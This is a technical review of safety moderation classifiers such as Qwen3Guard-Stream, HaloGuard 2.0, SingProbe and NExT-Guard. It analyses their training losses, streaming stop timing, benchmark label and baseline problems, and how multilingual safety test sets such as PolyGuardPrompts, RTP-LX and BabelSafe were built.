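Token-level classifiers may lose some accuracy because their training doesn't match how they classify a whole response. Qwen3Guard-Stream's training averages the loss over all tokens, so two falsely flagged tokens in a safe 200-token response account for only 1% of the terms in that average. But if the two tokens are adjacent, the model misclassifies the whole response.

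Ant Group's *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) describes a loss that puts more weight on such tokens. SingProbe is a small classifier that runs on the chatbot's own hidden states. Its training weights each token by the harm probability p that the classifier currently gives it:

w_t = exp(β p_t / c) / Σ exp(β p_s / c), summed over all tokens s in the response

The constant c controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. The factor β is close to zero while the classifier gives all tokens similar scores, which keeps the weights nearly equal early in training. β rises towards 1 as the scores spread out.

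In a safe response of 200 tokens, one token might score 0.9, a false alarm, while the others score 0.05. With equal weights, that token accounts for 0.5% of the total weight. With β at 1 and c at 0.1, a value chosen for illustration, it accounts for 96%, so training concentrates on the token that would have caused the mistake.

The same weighting helps with harmful responses that begin harmlessly. The label covers the whole response, but most of the weight goes to the tokens with high scores, so training barely penalizes the classifier for scoring the opening as harmless. SingProbe therefore doesn't need the compute-intensive rollouts that the Qwen team used to find where the harm begins.

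SingProbe's average F1 on responses is 86.2 with Qwen3-8B as the chatbot. Ant Group's earlier *SingGuard* paper reports 86.0 for the 8-billion-parameter generative Qwen3Guard in strict mode. The figures come from separate reports and may cover different test sets. SingProbe was trained on the official training splits of public safety datasets, which could give it an advantage on the matching test splits.

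Another possible remedy is to let the classifier carry evidence from one token to the next. *PGuard* (2026), from a separate team at Alibaba, compares a classifier that scores each position independently with versions that keep a running summary. One of them updates its summary m with the chatbot's hidden state h at each token:

m_t = a h_t + (1 − a) m_(t−1), where a = 1 − e^(−1/λ)

λ sets how far back the summary reaches. At λ = 10, each new token contributes about 9.5% of the summary, and the contribution of earlier tokens shrinks gradually. PGuard keeps several summaries with different values of λ. The team reports that versions with a memory detected harmful responses better than the version without one, on both text and multimodal tasks. The hidden state at a token already encodes the earlier text, but a small head apparently can't extract all the relevant information from that state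 alone.

#### A token-level model with the same average

HaloGuard 2.0 closes the gap the most. It averages 83.63 on the six public response sets, while the generative Qwen3Guard models with 4 and 8 billion parameters both average 83.57 in strict mode. HaloGuard has only 0.8 billion parameters and used the same decision rule for every set.

The tie depends heavily on SafeRLHF, where HaloGuard scores 81.7 and the 8-billion-parameter generative model scores 70.5. HaloGuard also leads on HarmBench but trails on the other four sets, including by 6.7 points on XSTest and 7.0 on WildGuardTest. Without SafeRLHF, HaloGuard averages 84.0 and the generative model averages 86.2.

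Lenin and colleagues chose HaloGuard's thresholds using the six test sets. To check how much this helped, they chose the thresholds on half of each set and scored the model on the other half, which gave an average of 83.3. This check doesn't account for the corrective training examples, which the team designed partly around the earlier model's errors on the same test sets. The team screened out copies and near-copies of test items, but the new examples could still have taught the model what is labeled harmful in those sets.

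On WildGuardTest, HaloGuard makes about 69 false alarms and misses about 85 of the harmful responses (30%). Preventing every false alarm would therefore eliminate less than half of its errors.

### What the test sets can and can't measure

A difference of two points between Qwen3Guard's forms is small compared with some of the problems in the test sets. SimpleSafetyTests and the HarmBench prompt set appear to contain only harmful prompts. On such a set, a model can't make a false alarm, so precision is always 100% and F1 depends only on the recall R:

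F1 = 2R / (1 + R)

A model that flagged every prompt in SimpleSafetyTests would score 100. The published scores fit this formula. A score of 99.5 corresponds to catching 99 of 100 harmful prompts, 99.0 to catching 98, and 97.4 to catching 95.

These two sets make up two-sevenths of the average on English prompts, and both forms score close to 100 on them, so including them makes the forms look more alike. Without them, the published gap at 8 billion parameters grows from 1.7 points to 2.2, and the token-level form's lead in strict mode grows from 0.5 to 0.9.

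A test set that mixes safe and harmful text can also have a high baseline. If 55.2% of SafeRLHF's responses are harmful, flagging all of them gives an F1 of 71.1. Every Qwen3Guard model scores below that, in either mode. The gap between the two 8-billion-parameter forms is largest on SafeRLHF, but both agree too poorly with the dataset's labels for the gap to be good evidence about their skill.

#### Different policies

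Test sets also follow different policies, as seen earlier in WildGuard's scores on Aegis and OpenAI's set. According to The Decoder, Shieldstral's researchers think public safety datasets group risks too differently to support a common set of categories.

The Qwen team found that policies vary more between prompt sets than between response sets. This makes the comparison on prompts harder to interpret, although its design is cleaner. The average depends on how many strict and permissive sets it includes, as the ToxicChat example shows.

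Choosing a separate threshold for each test set has a similar effect to choosing a mode. Lenin and colleagues found that per-set thresholds raised their own average by about three points, more than the usual difference between Qwen3Guard's two forms.

#### Wrong labels

Some of a model's measured errors on benchmarks are errors in the labels. Lenin and colleagues reviewed 3,107 errors made by an intermediate version of HaloGuard 2.0. They judged 66.6% to be the model's mistakes, and attributed 19.4% to wrong benchmark labels and 18.1% to differences in policy. The shares add up to more than 100% because some errors had two causes.

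The model's developers reviewed the errors themselves and applied their own policy, so they may have been too quick to blame the labels. Even if they overestimated the problem by half, wrong labels would still account for about one error in eight.

Wrong labels probably matter less for comparing Qwen3Guard's two forms than for comparing models from different developers. The Qwen forms share a policy and much of their training data, so they will often give the same answer on a mislabelled item and get the same score for it. Models with different policies are more likely to disagree on such items, and the one that answers incorrectly then gets the credit.

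Results on test sets with the same name can also differ greatly between papers. *SingGuard* reports an F1 of 90.4 on SafeRLHF responses for the 8-billion-parameter generative Qwen3Guard in strict mode, while the Qwen team reports 70.5. On BeaverTails, the two papers' scores differ by only 0.1 points. The SafeRLHF figures probably come from different samples or different ways of turning the dataset's annotations into labels. Comparing a generative model's score from one paper with a token-level model's score from another could therefore show a gap many times larger than the real one.

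### Tests by other teams

A useful independent test has to run both forms on the same text in a fixed mode. Several evaluations of Qwen3Guard include only the generative form. *SingGuard* tests that form in both modes, and *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety evaluation of Arabic language models, uses its 8-billion-parameter version. Lenin and colleagues list scores for both forms, but they take them from the Qwen team's report, so their comparison isn't independent confirmation.

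*PGuard* tests both 8-billion-parameter versions in strict mode, which is the right setting for comparing them. However, it comes from another Alibaba team, so its test is less independent than one from outside the company.

The SentGuard tests described earlier also included both forms, but on unfinished answers. The generative form wrongly flagged about twice as many safe answers as the token-level form. It also caught more of the harmful answers early, so some of the difference may come from a stricter threshold. Even so, the generative form's advantage on complete answers doesn't carry over to an application that must judge an answer while the chatbot is still writing it.

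## Whether token-level classifiers stop a response at the right moment

Lenin and colleagues add two timing errors to the ordinary false alarms and misses of a classifier that checks an answer while the chatbot is writing it. The classifier can stop an answer at an ambiguous opening when the rest would have been safe, or stop a harmful answer only after the user has read the harmful part.

Response-level F1 doesn't show either problem. It counts a safe answer stopped too soon like any other false alarm, and a harmful answer as correctly flagged however late the flag comes. *ADTGuard* (2026), which presents another streaming classifier, acknowledges this limit in its own streaming F1.

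Suppose a 200-token answer turns harmful at token 100. One classifier flags it at token 5, another at token 103 and another at token 200. Their timing differs greatly if we measure the delay:

delay = position of the first flag − position of the onset

The delays are −95, 3 and 100 tokens, where a negative number means the flag came before the harm. A short positive delay is manageable, because the application can hold back some text, as it does with SentGuard's sentence buffer. A buffer doesn't help with a large negative delay. A flag 95 tokens before the harm is based only on harmless text, so the classifier would probably also stop a safe answer with the same opening.

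### The Qwen team's timing test

To measure delay, the Qwen team asked annotators to mark the first sentence in which a response becomes unsafe or controversial, rather than an exact token. In the carbon monoxide answer described earlier, the annotators marked the second of four sentences. The team discarded responses with inconsistent annotations, which left 813 ordinary responses and 569 that also contain a reasoning trace.

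The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* found that Qwen3Guard-Stream's first flag fell inside the marked sentence in about 86% of the ordinary responses. For responses with reasoning traces, the report uses a looser measure, whether the model detected the harm within 128 tokens (about 2.6 seconds at 50 tokens a second). The model did so in about 66.8% of cases, and in the rest it flagged the response later or not at all. The Qwen team attributes the difficulty to the informal, unstructured style of reasoning traces.

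The 86% is less impressive than it looks because the marked sentence is the first one in 91% of these responses. A rule that flagged every response at its second token would have an exact hit rate of about 91%. A flag can come before the marked sentence only in the other 9%, or about 73 responses.

Comparing two teams' results gives a rough estimate of how many of those 73 responses were flagged early. The on-time rate in *Predict, Don't React* includes early flags, while the Qwen team's exact hit rate excludes them. Qwen3Guard-Stream was on time for 87.9% to 91.0% of responses, depending on its size and mode. Subtracting the 86% of exact hits leaves 1.9% to 5.0%, or about 15 to 41 responses with a flag before the marked sentence, which would be between a fifth and just over half of the 73. The estimate is uncertain because the Qwen team doesn't give the model size or mode behind its 86%,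 and the two teams may have run the model differently. It still suggests that early flags are common where the test allows them.

Late flags were rare in the StreamGuard team's test, at 2.2% of responses for the 8-billion-parameter model in strict mode.

#### Timing at a fixed false alarm rate

A classifier can stop harmful answers sooner by flagging more text, so its delay means little without its false alarm rate. *Run One, Get Two* (2026) compares three streaming classifiers on the same 813 responses, with a fixed limit on false alarms. They are Qwen3Guard-Stream, Ant Group's SingProbe, and the paper's own ToRA, a safety check for language models that run locally.

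| | ToRA | Qwen3Guard-Stream | SingProbe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses detected, 5% budget | 83.6% | 84.7% | 71.8% |
| Median delay, 5% budget | 5 tokens | 7 tokens | 7 tokens |
| Median delay, 1% budget | 8.3 tokens | 17 tokens | 12 tokens |

Reducing the budget from 5% to 1% more than doubled Qwen3Guard-Stream's median delay. Its exact hit rate at the 1% budget was 43.3%, about half the rate the Qwen team reported without a fixed budget. An operator who wants very few interruptions should therefore expect later stops. A median delay of 17 tokens would still fit inside the 40-token buffer that the Qwen team used with CARE, although some delays will be much longer.

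ToRA stops at the first token that scores above its threshold, while Qwen3Guard-Stream stops only after two unsafe tokens in a row. *Run One, Get Two* acknowledges that this difference may explain part of ToRA's lead on timing.

### NExT-Guard's timing test

*NExT-Guard*, published in March 2026, reports that Qwen3Guard-Stream tends to stop responses too early. The researchers sampled 300 responses from several safety test sets, choosing ones in which the harmful passage was easy to locate. Annotators marked the tokens that contained explicitly harmful content, and the researchers treated the first marked token as the point where the harmful content began.

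The team then recorded where each classifier first stopped a response, as a fraction of the response's length. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream and the Streaming Content Monitor, which Li and colleagues trained on FineHarm, both stopped responses near the beginning more often than the harm began there. NExT-Guard's stopping points were distributed much more like the human marks.

The paper shows this result only as a graph of distributions, so readers can't tell how often each classifier stopped too early, or by how many tokens. Similar distributions can also hide errors. If one response turns harmful 20% of the way through and another at 80%, a classifier that stopped the first at 80% and the second at 20% would match the human distribution exactly while getting both wrong. Comparing where the classifier flags each response with where the harm begins in that response would avoid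 this problem.

The results also depend on NExT-Guard's threshold, since a higher one produces later stops. The timing test doesn't measure how often that threshold causes false alarms.

#### How NExT-Guard works

NExT-Guard turns a guard model that judges complete text into a streaming one without labels for individual tokens. The NExT-Guard paper argues that such a model must already register signs of risk as it reads, or it couldn't reach a sound verdict at the end. Those signs are hard to find in a hidden state because each number in it can be involved in many concepts.

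NExT-Guard uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a much longer list of features, most of which are zero for any given token. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept. For a hidden state h, the autoencoder computes

z = TopK(W_enc (h − b))

ĥ = W_dec z + b

TopK keeps the k largest features and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the weights so that ĥ, the version rebuilt from the features, is as close as possible to h. The method then has five steps:

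1. Run the guard model and the autoencoder on texts with a safe or unsafe label for the whole text.
2. Record the highest value that each feature reaches in each text.
3. Score each feature j by how well these values separate the two groups: s_j = (μ_unsafe − μ_safe) / (σ_unsafe + σ_safe), where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation.
4. Keep the features with the highest scores, typically 32 of them.
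5. At each new token, multiply the value of each kept feature by its score and add up the results. Stop the response if the total exceeds a threshold.

For example, a feature might average 2.0 in unsafe texts and 0.2 in safe ones, with standard deviations of 0.8 and 0.4. Its score is 1.8 / 1.2 = 1.5, so a value of 3 at some token adds 3 × 1.5 = 4.5 to the risk there. Dividing by the standard deviations lowers the score of features that react strongly to a few texts and not at all to others.

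The paper calls the method training-free but is inconsistent about where the autoencoder comes from. It describes using public autoencoders already trained on the base model, but its experimental setup describes training one on Qwen3Guard-Gen. Either way, the method still needs labelled texts to select the features.

The approach also works on a model with no moderation training. With features from the middle or late layers of the ordinary Qwen3-8B, it had F1 scores between 80 and 85 on three sets of responses. A general language model therefore seems to have most of the risk signals already, without being trained as a guard model.

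NExT-Guard averages an F1 of 90.8 on three prompt sets, and the paper reports 84.4 for the best earlier streaming model. However, the paper's scores for Qwen3Guard are close to those the Qwen team published for loose mode, and the team's strict-mode scores for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream average 90.3 on the same sets. On responses, NExT-Guard's lead comes from SafeRLHF, where it scores 88.8 and Qwen3Guard-Stream scores 64.6 in strict mode. The two models are about level on Aegis 2.0, and NExT-Guard is 4.7 points behind on BeaverTails.

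If the timing test also used loose mode, it may understate how early Qwen3Guard-Stream can flag a response. Strict mode counts controversial tokens as well as unsafe ones, so its first flag can't come later than loose mode's.

### Why the two timing tests disagree

Much of the disagreement could come from how the teams marked where harmful content begins. In the earlier example about a neighbour's flat, the harmful sentence is "If you still want to get in, force the back one while he is at work." An annotator following the Qwen team's method would mark the whole sentence, so a flag at "want" would count as an exact hit. An annotator following NExT-Guard's method would probably mark "force" as the first harmful token, so the same flag would count as early. *Predict, Don't React* notes that marked sentences typically start with neutral wording like this.

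The samples also differ. Most of the Qwen team's responses turn harmful in the first sentence, where a flag at the very beginning still counts as a hit. NExT-Guard's sample must contain more responses that open harmlessly, since NExT-Guard reports so many flags before the harm begins.

The two findings are therefore compatible, since Qwen3Guard-Stream can usually flag the right sentence but do so before it contains anything harmful. Stopping a harmful answer early matters little, but the model might also stop safe answers with similar openings, and neither test includes any. Wang and colleagues consider stopping sensitive but harmless answers one of the two main weaknesses of streaming guard models.

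*SingStreamBench*, from the *SingProbe Technical Report*, tests whether a classifier leaves a harmless opening unflagged and flags harm promptly once it appears. SingProbe detected the fewest harmful responses of the three classifiers on the Qwen team's set, yet it came first on SingStreamBench, with an AUC of 98.6 compared with 94.5 for Qwen3Guard-Stream and 92.8 for ToRA. AUC is the probability, given here as a percentage, that a classifier scores a randomly chosen harmful response higher than a randomly chosen safe one. *Run One, Get Two* points out that the same language model marked where harm begins in SingStreamBench and labelled SingProbe's training data, which could favour SingProbe.

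NExT-Guard's developers believe token-level training causes early flags by teaching a classifier to react to isolated keywords. In some of their examples, Qwen3Guard-Stream flags harmless text even when it receives the response without the prompt. Keywords could explain those cases, but the developers chose them as illustrations, so the examples don't show how common the problem is.

### The prompt shortcut

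Lenin and colleagues found a different cause of early flags in HaloGuard 2.0. In its first training set, 97.8% of the harmful responses were harmful from the first token, because the models that wrote them had little safety training and tended to start answering straight away. Such data contains few examples of safe text turning harmful, so a classifier trained on it can do well by judging a response from the prompt, which is the prompt shortcut.

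The shortcut would have caused some errors even in training. About 264,000 responses in the training set are to prompts from its harmful categories, and at least 45% of these responses are safe, many of them refusals. Training therefore penalized the classifier somewhat for ignoring the responses, but apparently not enough.

To test for the shortcut, the team wrote two responses to each of 332 prompts. One turns harmful partway through, and the other stays safe. A classifier handles a pair correctly if it flags only the harmful response. A classifier that used nothing but the prompt would give both responses the same verdict and get every pair wrong. Flagging each response on a coin toss would get 25% of the pairs right. The first version of HaloGuard 2.0, which the team calls the base guard, had these results:

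| Responses flagged | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Only the harmful one | 13.9% |
| Both | 45.8% |
| Neither | 40.4% |
| Only the safe one | 0% |

On the harmful responses, the base guard's median first flag came 40 tokens before the onset. This fits the team's finding, described earlier, that with an intermediate version, responses that caused false alarms already had high scores at their first token.

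Lenin and colleagues also treat the 0% in the last row as evidence of the shortcut, arguing that a model that used the responses would sometimes get a pair backwards. This argument is weak, because a perfect classifier would never get a pair backwards either. The base guard was right every time its two verdicts differed, which suggests that it used some information from the responses. The better evidence for the shortcut is that the guard gave both responses the same verdict in 86% of pairs and flagged harmful responses long before the harm appeared.

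### Correcting the shortcut

Lenin and colleagues distinguish false alarms caused by the prompt from two other kinds. One occurs when a legitimate answer covers a dangerous topic, such as a defensive explanation of a software flaw. The other comes from ambiguous words, such as "shoot" in an answer about photography. More examples of safe text on sensitive topics can help with these two kinds. For false alarms caused by the prompt, the team argues that the classifier needs examples of both safe and harmful responses to the same prompt.

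They collected the base guard's errors on their own development data and on the six public test sets they use for evaluation. After removing the cases they attributed to wrong labels or different policies, they sorted the rest into types, including:

- flags caused by the prompt
- flags caused by ambiguous words
- refusals followed by compliance
- subtle harm involving everyday crimes, privacy or drugs
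- very short responses

Language models then wrote new examples of each type, which became the corrective set described earlier.

The team designed this set in response to two failed attempts. In the first, they relabelled 19,033 borderline responses as safe without adding matching harmful ones. The false positive rate halved, but recall fell by 17 points, as the classifier began to treat whole topics as safe.

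In the second set, different models wrote the safe and harmful responses in each pair. Accuracy on the matched-pair test rose from 13.9% to 88%, but average F1 on the six public test sets rose by only 0.16 points. Lenin and colleagues think the classifier had partly learned to recognise each model's writing style. A high score on the matched-pair test alone therefore doesn't show that a classifier has learned to judge content. So in the final set, the same model writes both responses in a pair, and a separate judge model checks both labels.

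#### Averaging the weights

The team trained a copy of the base guard on the corrective set. It then released the average of the two models:

released weight = ½ × base weight + ½ × corrective weight

The released model averages the weights of the base guard and the corrective model, so weights of 0.30 and 0.40 become 0.35. In an early round of this work, the corrective model had an average F1 of 69.1 on the public test sets, below the base guard's 72.8. A new model trained on both training sets together scored 70.7.

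Lenin and colleagues explain that the corrective model relied less on the prompt, but its scores were so close together that it was hard to find one threshold separating safe from harmful text. Averaging kept much of the correction and spread the scores out again. The released model's average F1 is 83.6.

### How much the correction achieved

The error rates of the base guard and the released model show where the gain of 10.8 points came from:

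| Test set | False positive rate, before and after | Harmful responses missed, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 0.0% / 0.0% | 15.5% / 7.0% |
| SafeRLHF | 28.5% / 17.7% | 31.2% / 21.1% |
| BeaverTails | 26.0% / 18.3% | 32.5% / 19.4% |
| XSTest | 14.1% / 5.4% | 14.1% / 6.4% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 27.7% / 27.0% | 23.9% / 7.9% |
| WildGuardTest | 14.1% / 4.9% | 28.7% / 30.1% |

XSTest and WildGuardTest consist mostly of safe responses to prompts that sound harmful, so they should benefit most from removing the prompt shortcut. They had the largest gains in F1, at 17.4 and 13.0 points, and their false positive rates both fell by more than 60%, which supports the team's explanation.

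On Aegis 2.0, the false positive rate hardly changed, and the improvement came from catching more harmful responses. The corrective set addressed several kinds of error, and the team didn't measure the effect of the matched pairs separately. The base guard was also a weak starting point. Its F1 scores of 71.7 on SafeRLHF and 72.3 on BeaverTails were about what it would have got by flagging every response.

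All of these results come from the model's developers. Choosing the thresholds on the test sets made little difference (the average was 83.3 with thresholds chosen on held-out data). The bigger concern is that the developers used errors on those test sets to guide the corrective data. A test by another team on data not used in development would give a fairer estimate.

Higher F1 also doesn't establish that the released model stops responses at a better moment. Lenin and colleagues give no matched-pair score for it, and they report that averaging undoes part of the improvement in timing. Onset recall measures how well a model catches harm that begins partway through a response. In a comparison from an earlier round, it was 47.6% for the equal average and 72.6% for the corrective model alone, but the average had the higher F1, at 81.0 compared with 76.3. This corrective model seems to be a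 different version from the one that scored 69.1, so the exact trade-off may vary between training rounds. Lenin and colleagues suggest giving the corrective model more weight where catching harm early matters more than overall F1.

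## How language coverage is measured

Most of the results so far come from English text, and most of the Chinese ones come from English tests in translation. Developers claim much wider coverage than that. Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *PolyGuard*, describe a moderation model for 17 languages, and the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* claims 119 languages and dialects. A claim to "support" a language can mean four different things, and Qwen3Guard-Gen has a different count for each:

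| What "support" can mean | Languages for Qwen3Guard-Gen |
|---|---|
| The backbone saw the language in its general training | Probably the 119 |
| The safety training included it | Probably about 17 |
| A test covered it | About 40 for prompts, 17 for responses |
| Speakers of it wrote or checked the test | About 40 for prompts, small samples in 16 for responses |

A language can appear in the backbone's pretraining data but not in the moderation training data or the evaluation data. For example, a model whose backbone was pretrained on Welsh news articles may interpret a Welsh question correctly, even if its moderation training included no Welsh examples of what to flag. Without a Welsh test set, its moderation accuracy in Welsh is unknown.

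### What Qwen3Guard's 119 languages rest on

The Qwen team doesn't say which meaning it intends. It credits the model's results in less common languages to the Qwen3 base model, so the figure of 119 languages most likely describes the base model's coverage.

The safety data covers far fewer than 119 languages. The team translated its original examples into 15 more languages with Qwen-MT, its own translation model, and checked the translations with software that detects mixed languages, a language model acting as judge, and manual review of random samples. If the originals were all in Chinese and English, the data covers 17 languages, and about 100 of the 119 had no safety examples.

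The data is also unevenly distributed across languages. Chinese makes up 26.6% of the samples, English 21.9% and Korean 9.9%, for a total of 58%. Ten more languages have between 2.5% (Thai) and 5.4% (Indonesian) each. The report lists 5.64% for all other languages, but its separate figures for prompts and responses add up to 4.64%, and only the lower figure brings the total to 100%. Of the 1.19 million samples, about 317,000 are in Chinese, about 30,000 are in Thai, and about 55,000 are in the unnamed languages.

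Qwen3Guard-Stream probably inherits these gaps, since its token labels depend on Qwen3Guard-Gen's verdicts.

For tests in other languages, the Qwen team used Kumar and colleagues' PolyGuardPrompts test set and RTP-LX, a set of toxic prompts from de Wynter, Watts and colleagues (2025). The Qwen report gives RTP-LX results for ten languages and an average for "other 30 languages". A January 2025 copy of the dataset's documentation on Ecosyste.ms lists only 38 languages, but the dataset has separate files for simplified and traditional Chinese, and for the German of Germany and of Switzerland. The Qwen team's 40 languages are therefore probably 38 languages in 40 files. About 80 of the 119 languages have no test in the report.

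A language may be tested for only one kind of harm. RTP-LX consists of sentence openings from Reddit, labelled for insults, bias, threats and similar content. It contains few requests for dangerous help, which also worry chatbot operators. PolyGuardPrompts includes such requests, but only in 17 languages. For the other 21 languages in RTP-LX, a good score shows that the model recognises abusive language but gives little indication of whether it would flag a request for bomb-making instructions.

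A reasonable argument for the broad claim is that a multilingual backbone can apply what it learned from safety examples in one language to text in another. The Qwen team presents the scores on the "other" languages as evidence of this. But those 30 languages include German, Portuguese and Thai, each of which had 30,000 to 36,000 safety samples. The average mixes them with languages that may have had none, so it doesn't show how well the model does in a language without safety data. Separate averages for languages inside and outside the safety data would show this.

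### How the main test sets were built

Besides PolyGuardPrompts and RTP-LX, recent comparisons use BabelSafe, from Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *BABELSAFE*. The three sets differ most in who put the text into each language and who decided what counts as harmful:

| | PolyGuardPrompts | RTP-LX | BabelSafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | About 29,000 items | About 1,100 toxic prompts per language | 20,000 test items, plus 31,000 for training |
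| Languages | 17 | 27, later 38 | 12, with separate sets for French and Canadian French |
| Source of the non-English text | GPT-4o translates an English set | One professional translator per language, plus new local prompts | Language models write it in each language |
| Source of the labels | Carried over from English | Three annotators per language | Five language models |
| Part played by speakers | Check 50 items per language | Translate and label the prompts | Check 80 items per language |

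#### PolyGuardPrompts and PolyGuardMix

PolyGuardPrompts is a 17-language version of the test split of WildGuardMix, an English set of prompts and responses. GPT-4o translated each item, criticised its own translation, and then revised it. The English test split has 1,725 items, so the 17 versions total about 29,000. A mislabelled or ambiguous English item therefore appears 17 times, and the set is much less varied than its size suggests.

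Each language has even fewer harmful responses, about 285 if the share is the same as the 16.7% in the English original. If a model catches 75% of them, that rate has a margin of error of about five points either way, which matters when comparing languages only a few points apart.

PolyGuardMix, the companion training set, has 1.91 million samples. About 1.47 million are translations of WildGuardMix's training data, and the other 430,000 or so come from real conversations with chatbots in various languages. Kumar and colleagues used cheaper open models for the training translations, and the quality varied by language. In a sample of these models' translations, GPT-4o rated 75% of the Hindi responses entirely correct, but only 48% of the Chinese ones.

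Llama Guard 3 and GPT-4o assigned harm categories to the English items, and a larger Llama model settled disagreements, with WildGuardMix's existing labels as a further guide. The translations received the labels of their English originals. GPT-4o alone labelled the real conversations, which had no English original.

People checked only 50 translated items in each of the 16 languages other than English, so Kumar and colleagues overstate the checking when they call the translations "human-verified". The 50 items were split evenly between training and test data, which means about 25 of the 1,725 test items in each language were checked. If 4% of the translations in some language were seriously wrong, a check of 25 would have a 36% chance of finding none of them (0.96^25). The check can reveal that a translator is bad at a language, but it can't remove the individual bad items.

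The annotators had to be fluent in English and the target language, though not necessarily native speakers. They rated the translations 81 out of 100 on average, from 76 for Japanese to 85 for Hindi. They also labelled each English sentence and its translation as safe or harmful. Agreement between the majority labels for a sentence and its translation averaged 0.94 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Kumar and colleagues take this as a sign that the translations preserved the meaning. But the same people judged both versions, and an annotator who has just labelled the English sentence harmful is likely to give its translation the same label.

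Agreement between different annotators was much lower. The paper's text gives an alpha of 0.46, while its per-language figures average about 0.41. Agreement was no better on the English originals than on the translations, so the main difficulty, whatever the language, was deciding what counts as harmful.

PolyGuard's developers also trained their model on PolyGuardMix, which has the same English source and labelling method as PolyGuardPrompts, so the model should do better on that test than on an unrelated one.

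#### RTP-LX

People did far more of the work on RTP-LX. De Wynter and colleagues started from 1,000 English prompts. Half were openly toxic, and the other half were milder but had led to a toxic continuation. A professional translator for each language then adapted them, replacing American references with local ones where that made sense. In Haitian French, for example, George Washington could become the revolutionary leader Toussaint Louverture. Many of the American references stayed because readers elsewhere know them too.

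For most languages, the team also collected 50 to 100 new prompts. Each had to be free of profanity, hard to translate into English, and likely to lead to something a native speaker would find offensive. A translated test can't contain such prompts. About ten of the languages in the later release don't have them because of a lack of money.

Three annotators per language, none of them the translator, rated each prompt for overall toxicity and seven narrower harms. Their agreement was 0.62 on weighted kappa, a measure similar to alpha that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. Annotators in every language received the same set of values to consult when in doubt, which makes the labels easier to compare across languages but may have reduced the local judgement that the team was trying to capture.

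The size of *RTP-LX* has changed over time. The paper counts 28 languages, and the project page gives this as 27 with Chinese counted once for each script. Most of these languages are at level 3 or above on a scale from 0 to 5 for how much data a language has online, and the paper calls level 3 "low-resource". That group includes Thai, Indonesian and Ukrainian, which have far more text online than most of the world's languages.

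RTP-LX's other weakness is that most of its prompts are toxic. As on SafeRLHF, a model that flagged every prompt would get a good F1 even if it couldn't read the language. De Wynter and colleagues found that Llama Guard agreed with the human labels more often than any other language model they tested, but came second to last on weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement.

#### BabelSafe and the Nemotron set

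BabelSafe starts from local rules. Zhao and colleagues collected 17 laws, draft laws and official guidelines on AI from 13 countries and regions. GPT-5 extracted safety rules from each document in its original language, and language models then wrote prompts that break a rule or come close to breaking it. The prompts come in three levels:

1. Seed prompts break a rule directly, and each has a safe counterpart with minimal changes.
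2. Refined prompts hide the violation in professional or bureaucratic wording, with local institutions and customs as background.
3. Attack-enhanced prompts add text designed to get past a moderation model.

An item stayed in the set only if at least four of five language models gave it the same label. This filter removes many bad labels, but also the borderline cases that a moderation model is most likely to get wrong. The human check covered 20 items of each of four types in every language, with ten annotators per item. The annotators agreed with the labels 81.6% of the time.

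BabelSafe avoids translation, but its text may still not sound like what people in each country write. Language models wrote it, and the Turkish or Korean requests they produce may be heavily influenced by English. Speakers checked whether the labels were right, but that doesn't show whether the text sounds natural.

Policy also affects the scores. Zhao and colleagues supplied the relevant rule with each item for models that accept a written policy. Qwen3Guard-Gen and other models with fixed policies classified the items without it, so their errors on Korean items could result from the missing Korean rule rather than poor comprehension of Korean.

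Zhao and colleagues also use Nemotron-Safety-Guard-Dataset-v3, which tests both prompts and responses. It comes from *CultureGuard* (2025), by Joshi, Paul and colleagues, whose title describes the dataset as "culturally-aware". Zhao and colleagues nevertheless group it with PolyGuardPrompts among benchmarks that rely mainly on translation and general harm categories and are not based on regional law.

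### What translated tests keep and what they lose

The advantage of a translated test is that every language gets the same items. If a model catches 90 of 100 harmful prompts in English and 75 of the same 100 in Thai, the drop must come from the model's handling of Thai or from the translation. If the two languages had separate tests, the drop could also come from harder Thai prompts.

Translation also works better for some kinds of harm than others. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, argue that harmful behaviour varies less between languages than the words people use for it. A demand for payment or an attempt to isolate someone from friends has the same purpose in Swedish as in Arabic. Two of the three authors work for the Swedish company Tuteliq, and the paper presents the claim as a hypothesis that still needs testing. If it is right,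 a translated test can measure fairly well whether a model recognises harmful requests of this sort, but is least reliable for slurs, slang and allusion.

A translation can also change the meaning of a test item while the label stays the same. "I hope you break a leg tonight" is a friendly wish to an English-speaking actor, but translated word for word, it becomes a wish for an injury in many languages. The item is still labelled "safe", so the test counts a false alarm when a moderation model reasonably flags the translation. Similarly, if a translator replaces a slur with a polite word and leaves the label at "harmful", the test counts a missed detection when a model reasonably lets the translation through.

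In *Aya Model* (2024), a paper on a multilingual language model, the developers chose prompts that counted as non-toxic in English and translated them into a range of languages. Automatic toxicity scoring then rated more of the prompts toxic in some languages than in others. Either the translations had changed the prompts or the scoring was stricter in some languages, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

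Text that has no English original is a harder problem. De Wynter and colleagues give the example of the question "What is the role of a monarch in a country?", which would be an ordinary homework question in most places. In Thailand, where criticism of the royal family can have legal consequences, an answer could be sensitive. A perfect translation into Thai wouldn't help, because the English question is labeled "safe" and the people building the English set would have had no reason to include it.

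Tests can also miss slurs and indirect insults. As a baseline, de Wynter and colleagues checked their toxic prompts against lists of offensive words in each language. The lists caught 24% of the prompts on average, ranging from 10% in Japanese to 46% in Thai. Some of the variation between languages comes from the quality of the lists. The lists also caught about eight percentage points fewer of the locally written prompts than of the adapted ones. Most of the toxic prompts contain no listed word, so a test with mostly explicit language would leave out what makes these prompts difficult to classify.

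Translated sets also keep the mix of harms in the English originals. In PolyGuardMix, the most common categories in the translated part are non-violent crime and hate, while in the real conversations they are sex crimes and sexual content. The difference may come more from how each set was collected than from language. Either way, a model's average score on translated prompts may be a poor guide to how well it handles the requests it gets in use.

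Translation limits which languages can be tested. Kumar and colleagues left out low-resource languages, those with little text available for training, because they had no translation model good enough to cover them. Moderation models also tend to be weak in these languages, so translation tends to leave out the languages where a test would be most useful.

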